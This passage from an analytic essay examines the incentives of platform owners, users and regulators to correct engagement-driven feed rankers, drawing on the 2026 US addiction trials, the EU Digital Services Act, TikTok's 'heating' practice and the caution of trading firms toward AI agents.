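These results give owners a selfish reason to restrain their systems and run longer tests. The results apply to things that drive users away, but in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, hard-to-resist content keeps users on the platform until they get no benefit from visiting. An owner who watches only for users leaving would intervene too late.

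People may also stay because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. The students wanted $59 on average if other students stayed, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, including themselves. A platform could lose very few users even though many wished it did not exist.

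### Advertisers and fines

Advertisers are the paying customers of most feeds, so their complaints could matter more than users' complaints. In the summer of 2020, more than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech. Facebook's third-quarter revenue still rose 22% from a year earlier, partly because it had millions of smaller advertisers. Twitter was more vulnerable. Elon Musk said in July 2023, nine months after buying it, that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

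Such losses give a platform a reason to keep advertisements away from offensive posts. It can often do this by moving the advertisement without changing the feed. Advertisers also have little reason to object if a user spends too long watching harmless videos, because the user then sees more advertisements.

A fine raises w only if the owner expects a better feed to reduce the fine. Suppose a feature brings in 2% of a company's revenue every year, and regulators take five years to act against it. By then it has earned 10% of a year's revenue. The largest fine under the EU's Digital Services Act is 6%, so the company comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught. The Act also allows the European Commission to charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with a decision. A charge at that maximum would exceed what the feature earns, so the company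 would have good reason to remove the feature once the charge began.

### The 2026 trials

In the United States, private plaintiffs and state governments have tried to make platforms pay for harm to young users. Thousands of lawsuits are pending, and courts have picked a few as test cases. The main outcomes in 2026 were:

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta, over harms to children | The jury found Meta liable in March, and the combined penalty was $942 million |
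| K.G.M., a young woman, against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles | The jury found both negligent in March and awarded $6 million |
| R.K.C., due for trial in August | Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled, and the plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta |
| State attorneys general against Meta in California | Meta settled in August for roughly $17 billion to $18 billion and agreed to changes for teenagers |
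| S.J. and K.D.B., two teenagers, in Los Angeles | All four companies settled before opening statements in November |

The Los Angeles jury reached its verdict on 25 March, a day after the New Mexico verdict (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June, the judge rejected Meta and Google's requests to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

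An award of $6 million is trivial for either company, but if 3,000 similar cases ended the same way, the total would be $18 billion, about the size of Meta's settlement with the states. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts that settlement at $17.1 billion, while *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts it at more than $18 billion. Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, so $18 billion is about 40 days of revenue at that rate, which is a large sum but does not threaten the company's survival.

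Paying for past harm does not by itself give Meta a reason to improve its feeds. The changes it agreed to make for teenagers affect how the apps work more directly, and the prospect of further lawsuits may encourage more changes. In the latest Los Angeles case, the plaintiffs blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Such features could increase what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. A company could remove them without changing its ranking formula, so even successful lawsuits may leave the objective unchanged.

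The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. They have settled most of the test cases and appealed the Los Angeles verdict, so they still cannot be sure how much future harm would cost them. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the first school district chosen for trial also settled with all the companies.

In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, its largest penalty of the year, after a jury decided that it had deceived Facebook users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech. Meta plans to appeal, according to The Korea Times. The penalty was unrelated to addictive design. If it stands, it will give companies a strong reason to be careful about what they tell users, but a much weaker reason to change what they show them.

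### Rivals, and the danger of knowing

The most obvious reason not to intervene is lost engagement. In the four-attribute example, moving from the proxy's maximum to the state that is best for people reduces the owner's revenue and engagement by 29%. Real repairs have often caused much smaller losses, but Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend one at Facebook if it would materially reduce the company's main engagement measure.

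A platform that makes its product less engaging loses more if users can move to a rival. In the 2020 election experiment, people who lost Facebook's or Instagram's ranked feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Suppose two platforms each consider turning off autoplay at night. If only one does so, it loses $10 million, of which $6 million goes to its rival because users switch and $4 million disappears because users go to bed. If both do so, each loses only the $4 million.

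Now suppose the change would save each company $7 million in legal costs. A company that makes the change alone loses $3 million, while each gains $3 million if both make it. But if one has already made the change, the other gains $6 million by keeping autoplay, compared with $3 million by making the change too. Each would benefit from a rule that bound them both, but neither would make the change without one.

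Meta owes $5 billion of its settlement with the states only if they reach similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. This condition gives the states a large financial reason to bind Meta's rivals too, and it suggests that Meta would lose less from restraint if they were bound.

An owner may also avoid finding out whether its system does harm, because a study of users' well-being may become evidence against the company that commissioned it. American courts can often award extra damages against a company that knew of a danger and ignored it. As The Straits Times points out, settling before trial keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. Meta's August settlement came the day after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified, and before Zuckerberg had been called.

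Suppose a platform is deciding whether to study the effect of autoplay on teenagers' sleep, and thinks there is an even chance that the study will find harm. Without the study, it expects to pay $10 million in damages. If the study finds no harm, it expects to pay $2 million. If the study does find harm, ignoring it would cost $30 million, while fixing the problem would still leave $4 million in damages, plus the lost engagement. If the fix costs $20 million in engagement, the average cost with the study is

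½ × (20 + 4) + ½ × 2 = $13 million

so the platform does better not to look. The study is worthwhile only if the fix costs less than $14 million. Good's theorem, which says that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, does not help here, because the information also changes what other people can prove in court.

A company that does not know about a danger can still be negligent if it should have noticed it. The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks their systems create. But under these duties companies have some choice about how hard they look for dangers.

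### Why trading firms keep people in charge

A trading firm has a much simpler reason to stop a runaway program, because its own money is at stake. It does not need to care about anyone else. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million for each minute its program ran. A risk manager who cost $500,000 a year would pay for herself by preventing one loss as large as Knight's total every 900 years.

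This helps explain why financial firms have been slow to give AI agents authority to trade. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, fewer than 10% of firms expected to let agents take actions such as executing trades or approving outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. 凤凰网, summarising a Financial Times report of 13 November, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. Such firms have long used conventional algorithms that place orders without a person approving each one, so the restriction presumably applies to newer systems that would choose what to trade.

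Traders also expect to stay in charge for some time. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that they cite the risk of agents going rogue and the value of human relationships. Their jobs depend on this forecast being right, so it is weaker evidence than what their employers do.

Some companies are testing how much they can delegate to AI agents. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* reports that agents from Microsoft and the bank BNY negotiated the price of a US Treasury trade. Microsoft's treasury staff had told the company's agent what would count as a satisfactory deal, BNY had restricted what the agents could do and whom they could deal with, and people approved the result. Singh's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* describes a trial by JPMorgan and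 the South Korean company Hyundai Card in which agents carried out simulated currency deals without approval as long as they stayed within set limits. The system rejected any other request or referred it to a person.

A JPMorgan executive involved in that trial said accountability and the risk of letting agents act without direct oversight were bigger hurdles than technology. The two companies plan to test more complex deals between several agents in the first half of 2027. If those tests go well, firms may become more willing to remove the approval step, since it takes time and staff.

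Managers are already thinking about the savings. *AI could shrink trader roles* quotes one who asks whether firms would rather have eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager than ten traders. If each agent referred 40 decisions a day to the risk manager, she would have about 90 seconds for each, working eight hours without a break. She might end up clicking through them, as the Citigroup trader did with 711 warnings.

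Karim Awenat, a head of trading at the asset manager Invesco, thinks cost-cutting has gone too far. In The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress*, he says firms have used automation to handle more volume with fewer traders, leaving trading desks understaffed. Even if such a desk has a kill switch, its traders may be too busy to notice when to use it.

Firms may regret these savings most in a crisis. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) argues that human oversight remains critical because AI systems are least reliable when markets are under the most stress. Supervisors are also busiest then. A firm that staffs for an ordinary day's problems will have too few people when several agents fail at once.

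Owners' reasons to keep and use control mostly concern the firm's own losses. A trader who approves an agent's orders is protecting her employer, but she has no similar reason to reject a profitable order that worsens a market fall or that results from several firms' algorithms learning not to compete.

### Will customers demand controllable machines?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that customers will prefer machines that defer to people and learn what they want, which gives makers a strong economic incentive to build them. He imagines a household robot that cooks the family's cat for dinner because it does not understand what the cat means to them. One such accident could ruin the market for household robots, so even the maker's competitors would want the problem solved.

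The argument works well when the customer is also the person harmed, can see the harm, and knows which machine caused it. Trading firms largely meet these conditions for their own losses. A bank has no use for an agent it cannot stop, and trading firms' caution about AI agents supports Russell's view.

Feeds meet the conditions less well. Users do not usually pay, and they may never learn that a ranking formula left them angrier or short of sleep. The owner wants a ranker it can control, and already has one. Owners therefore have a commercial interest in machines that defer to them, and they may direct those machines against users' wishes.

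With subscriptions, the paying customer would more often be the user, and someone who regretted her evenings on an app could cancel. But a subscription service also profits when people find it hard to stop watching, if the habit makes them renew. Its owner would have a better reason to care about what users want on reflection only if enough of them decided whether to renew on that basis.

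## Should owners, users or the public hold the override?

Owners have little reason to correct harms to other people, so someone else may need the power to do so. Economists know a version of this problem from contracts. No contract can specify what should happen in every situation, so much depends on who decides the cases it leaves open.

### What a contract leaves open

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete agreement does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything and some terms would cost too much to write or enforce. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that written objectives for AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, which makes misspecification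 routine and largely unavoidable.

In economics, a control right is the authority to decide what happens in cases a contract doesn't cover. A standard result is that the two parties to a contract do best together when control goes to the one whose decisions in those cases have more effect on their joint profit.

Suppose a platform could spend $6 million on research that would make its feed worth $10 million more to the company and its users together. If the platform controls the ranker, it keeps $8 million of the gain, so it does the research. If users could veto its changes, it would have to bargain with them and might keep only $5 million, so it would not do the research. Users could put $1 million worth of effort into organising their feeds, for a gain of $3 million. They would keep $2 million of that with control and $500,000 without it, so they would make the effort only with control.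 The net gain is $4 million under platform control and $2 million under user control, which favours platform control.

But this result includes only the parties to the agreement. If the research also helps false rumours spread, at a cost of $5 million to outsiders, giving the platform control produces a net loss of $1 million. The politician in the angry claim never agreed to anything, so the result is no reason to let the platform decide for them.

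Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a model by the economists Aghion and Tirole, who separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to get one's way in practice. A regulator that can order changes to a ranker but must ask the platform how it works has formal authority but little real authority. Better information would help the regulator, but in this model an agent who expects a well-informed superior to intervene has less reason to find things out. That would give platforms another reason, besides the fear of lawsuits, to run fewer internal studies.

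Outside institutions fill many of the gaps in human contracts. A worker paid for each box she moves will walk around a vase in her path, although her contract does not mention vases, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke the vase. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to this problem will need machines that can predict what a community would punish. Today's ranking systems mostly predict clicks and watch time, so people have to enforce the community's norms from outside.

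Four tests help in choosing who those people should be. The table applies them to feeds.

| | Owner | User | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it see the harm? | It has the best data but may prefer not to look | She sees her own feed and little else | It can study many people, often with the owner's data |
| Can it act in time? | Within hours | At once, on her own feed | Often only after years |
| Does it gain by acting? | When the harm costs it money | When the harm is hers | When voters or officials care |
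| Does it answer to anyone? | To shareholders, if it has others, and to courts | To nobody | To courts and voters |

### Owners who use the override for themselves

In February 2023, Elon Musk's post about the Super Bowl received 9.1 million views, while President Biden's received nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reports that Musk flew back to California that night to demand an explanation, and that about 80 people worked on the problem. By the next afternoon, Twitter was multiplying the scores of his posts by 1,000 and had exempted him from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed.

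The angry claim in the ranking example scored 0.78, so with a multiplier of 1,000, any post by Musk that would otherwise have scored more than 0.00078 would rank above it. Engineers had considered that his reach might be low partly because so many people had blocked or muted him. If so, the boost cancelled out the effect of those users' choices on everyone else's feeds.

Musk denied the report. *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023) says that he called the article "bogus" and said that six months of data on his likes and views showed no unusual boost. He acknowledged a bug that had briefly made replies as prominent as ordinary posts. The reporters stood by their story, which relied on interviews and internal documents. Outsiders cannot settle the matter. If the report is accurate, the staff and the ranker complied within a day, which is exactly what control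 is supposed to achieve, but a fully controllable system carries out vain orders as readily as sensible ones.

TikTok's staff have a similar tool, which they call "heating". Gizmodo's *Behind the Scenes, TikTok Employees Are Pulling the Strings of Virality*, which summarises an investigation by Forbes, describes how employees pick videos by hand and push them into users' feeds without a label. According to an internal document, heated videos made up 1% to 2% of daily views. TikTok replied that in the United States only a few people could approve such videos, which made up about 0.002% of those in the feed. Both figures could be right if heated videos get, on average, 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video.

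TikTok's policy allowed heating for several purposes, including attracting influencers and promoting relevant videos that the algorithm had missed. Promoting missed videos is a reasonable use of an override, like an editor moving the clinic note above the angry claim. But some employees broke the policy by heating their own or their spouses' videos, and one account gained more than 3 million views this way. TikTok could keep the useful part by labelling heated videos and recording who chose each one and why. European trading firms must keep similar records when they change an algorithm.

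Without such records, outsiders can see that a feed has changed but not whether anyone ordered it. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* describes a study of engagement around 13 July 2024, when Musk endorsed Donald Trump. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, far more than for other accounts. This could reflect a change to the ranking or public interest in Musk after the endorsement, which came on the day someone tried to kill Trump. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) found that X showed right-leaning posts by default to new accounts that followed nobody. This could also happen without an order, for example if such posts attracted more replies.

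Owners can also repair a feed quickly. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* covers a study of 715 American users, which found that X tended to amplify posts that conflicted with their stated values. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in August 2026 that this was no longer true. He said angry replies had been leading the ranker to show people more of what angered them, so in July X had multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for posts from friends, which greatly reduced the problem. Engadget's reporter saw no improvement, though one person's feed is weak evidence. No user could have made that change for everyone, and a regulator would have taken much longer.

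### Users and the rankers they could choose

Users know things about their own evenings that no platform measures, and they have no reason to boost the platform owner's posts. But the platform designs their controls and decides how much weight to give them. To remove that dependence, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed "middleware" in 2020, which would let users hand the ranking of their feeds to an outside company or organisation of their choice.

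In one version, the platform would send a list of candidate posts to the outside service, which would score them and send back a ranking. A service that counted only likes would put the clinic note first, at 0.20 to 0.08. The user would have to choose a service once, instead of pressing a button on hundreds of posts. She could leave a service that served her badly, and the platform could no longer ignore her.

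Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues used browser extensions to re-rank feeds, which shows that outsiders can do this on a desktop computer without the platform's help. But the researchers recruited the participants and assigned the rankings, so the trials don't show how many people would choose such a service themselves.

Bluesky, a social network that opened to the public in February 2024, provides a better test. Anyone can publish a feed there by running a small program that returns a list of posts, and other users can add that feed to their app alongside Bluesky's own. Users had built more than 25,000 feeds by the public launch. This is good evidence that many people want to make feeds, but not of how many people read them. Bluesky also attracts people who are unhappy with other platforms' rankers. On the large platforms, where few people adjust anything, I expect most users would keep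 the default.

Someone also has to pay for the outside service. If it sells advertising, it will have as much incentive as the platform did to hold users' attention. The legal scholar Daphne Keller has raised this problem. She has also raised a privacy problem, because a service that ranks a user's feed may need to read posts by friends who never agreed to that.

Even a perfect service might give people what harms them. For example, someone recovering from an eating disorder could choose a feed of dieting videos. One answer is that adults are entitled to make bad choices, and that otherwise a company with worse motives would choose for them. This argument is persuasive for people who choose calmly and can change their minds, but less so for children or people scrolling on impulse.

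Giving users the override does not work for harm to others. If 10,000 people each choose a feed that repeats a false claim about a politician, all of them may be content with it. Users who never meet the people they harm have little reason to correct the feed, and nobody can hold them to account for choosing it.

### Europe's open-ended duty

The EU's Digital Services Act gives public institutions part of the override. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the serious risks from their design and algorithms, including risks to public health, children, elections and civic debate. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which may include changing a recommender. The law does not list every harmful feature and leaves the European Commission and the courts to fill the gaps, much as the parties to a contract may leave some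 terms for a third party to settle later.

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender, which it said could put users into "autopilot mode". It preliminarily found that TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok, the owner, had those figures, so it could detect a possible harm but, in the Commission's view, did not assess it properly.

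The Commission also judged that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll after a period of use, adding effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. The breaks would reduce what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

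The EU process is slow. The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024 and took two years to reach these preliminary findings. This kind of public control is therefore far better suited to a lasting feature, such as infinite scroll, than to a ranking that goes wrong for a week.

### American laws and free speech

California's law on addictive feeds, SB 976, bars platforms from sending minors a feed personalised from their past behaviour unless a parent consents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. The state therefore gives parents the override. If a parent does nothing, the personalised feed stays off under SB 976, whereas TikTok's parental controls leave the feed as it is.

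Platforms object that choosing what to show people is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. They rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how platforms moderate political content. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to allow and how to arrange them, much as a newspaper does. But the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, and it did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expression.

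Federal judge Edward Davila relied on that distinction when he refused to block SB 976 on 5 August 2026. He held that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In his view, a platform makes a value judgement when it removes posts about self-harm, but not when it shows cat videos because a model predicts people will watch them.

The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because someone at X decided how heavily a block should count against a post, which is a judgement about what matters. Under the ruling, a platform that ranks purely for engagement also has a weaker claim to protection than one that ranks for accuracy or civility as well, so adding such goals might help a company resist regulation. Users gain if the goals are genuine, but a company could give them a tiny weight and keep the feed as it was.

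In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mackey (2026) objects instead that teenagers have their own right to receive speech that other users have posted and a platform recommends. A 17-year-old whose parents refuse consent loses personalised recommendations on every subject, including those she has good reason not to discuss at home. I find this objection stronger than the platforms' because it concerns the person the law is meant to protect. Google, Meta and TikTok are still fighting the law, and in September they urged an appeals court to block it (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

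Laws that define the harm in general terms have done worse in court. Arkansas told platforms not to "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors. *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) reports that a judge blocked this as too vague, partly because a platform would be liable if a single child became addicted in a way the platform could not have foreseen. In March 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a block on parts of another state law, which restricted uses of data "materially detrimental" to children. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the court thought it unclear whether that covered lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings.

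Like the people who write a ranker's objective, lawmakers cannot state the harm precisely, and American courts will not let them leave it vague. A law that specifies a switch and who controls it avoids this problem, but it can fail for other reasons. The Arkansas law, for example, also turned off notifications to minors at night by default. The judge accepted that the state had a significant interest in children's sleep but found that it had not tailored the rule closely enough.

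### When the state chooses who controls the feed

A government can also change who owns the ranker. In 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of the American business. One fear was that China's government could make ByteDance promote propaganda, which staff had the means to do through "heating", the practice of boosting chosen videos by hand. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but it relied on the government's concern about Americans' data, not the fear of manipulation.

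In January 2026, TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20%. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15% each. The venture is responsible for retraining the recommender on American users' data. President Trump's administration brokered the deal. In September 2025, Trump had said he would make the feed "100% MAGA" if he could, but added that it would treat every group fairly.

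That remark shows why people worry about giving the state this power, though it isn't evidence that anyone has changed the feed for political reasons. A government that can remove an owner it distrusts can also favour one it likes, and the new owner will know it has to please the government. An earlier draft agreement contained a narrower remedy, which would have restricted the override without giving it to new owners. As TikTok described the agreement to Gizmodo, only vetted staff in a separate American security unit could have heated videos in the United States.

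Some public powers are also much easier to abuse than others. An official could do far more to help a political party with the power to decide which posts endanger "civic debate" than with the power to order a pause in autoplay at midnight. The Digital Services Act contains both kinds of power. The courts can review the Commission's decisions, but a review that ends after an election is too late to undo an earlier order's effect on the vote.

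### Can several people hold it at once?

Trading already has several layers of override, from a firm's own kill switch to market-wide circuit breakers. These rarely conflict because each can only stop trading, and can do so without the others.

Letting more people stop a system catches more faults but also causes more needless stops. Suppose an owner, a user and a regulator each notice 60% of faults, and each wrongly stops a sound system 5% of the time.

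| Rule | Faults caught | Sound systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 60% | 5% |
| Any of the three can stop it | 94% | 14% |
| All three must agree | 22% | 0.01% |

These figures hold only if the three make their mistakes independently. If the user and the regulator learn of faults only from the owner's data, they will miss most of the faults the owner misses, and the 94% will fall towards 60%. Independent access to data therefore matters as much as the number of people who hold the override.

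Letting anyone stop the system works for features that can be turned off, such as autoplay, notifications, profiling and heating, but not for the order of posts, because moving one post down moves another up. If a user wants more political argument and a regulator wants less, neither is asking to turn something off, so one request has to take priority over the other.

I think an adult user's choices about her own feed should prevail over the owner's. The Amsterdam court took this view when it ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of a feed without profiling. The public should prevail over the user when the harm falls on other people, preferably through a court that has heard both sides, as in a defamation case. The owner can decide the rest, provided it keeps a record that outsiders can inspect. These rules would not have stopped Musk from ordering the boost in February 2023, but they would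 have required a record of his order and let users refuse the boost on their own feeds.

It is hardest to decide who should hold the override when an adult's feed harms only herself. The Commission complains that TikTok's breaks are too easy to dismiss, but if TikTok made them impossible to dismiss, the state would be deciding when she has to stop watching. If she could instead set a limit in the afternoon and change it only the next day, her considered choice would prevail over both TikTok and her impulses at midnight.

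Emergency powers also need a rule about who can restart the system. The CME's pause in the flash crash ended automatically after five seconds. Under Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can require platforms to act against a serious threat to public security or health, but the measures can last no more than three months unless it renews them. An open-ended order to demote certain posts would in practice become part of the ranker's objective, and users could not tell who had written it.
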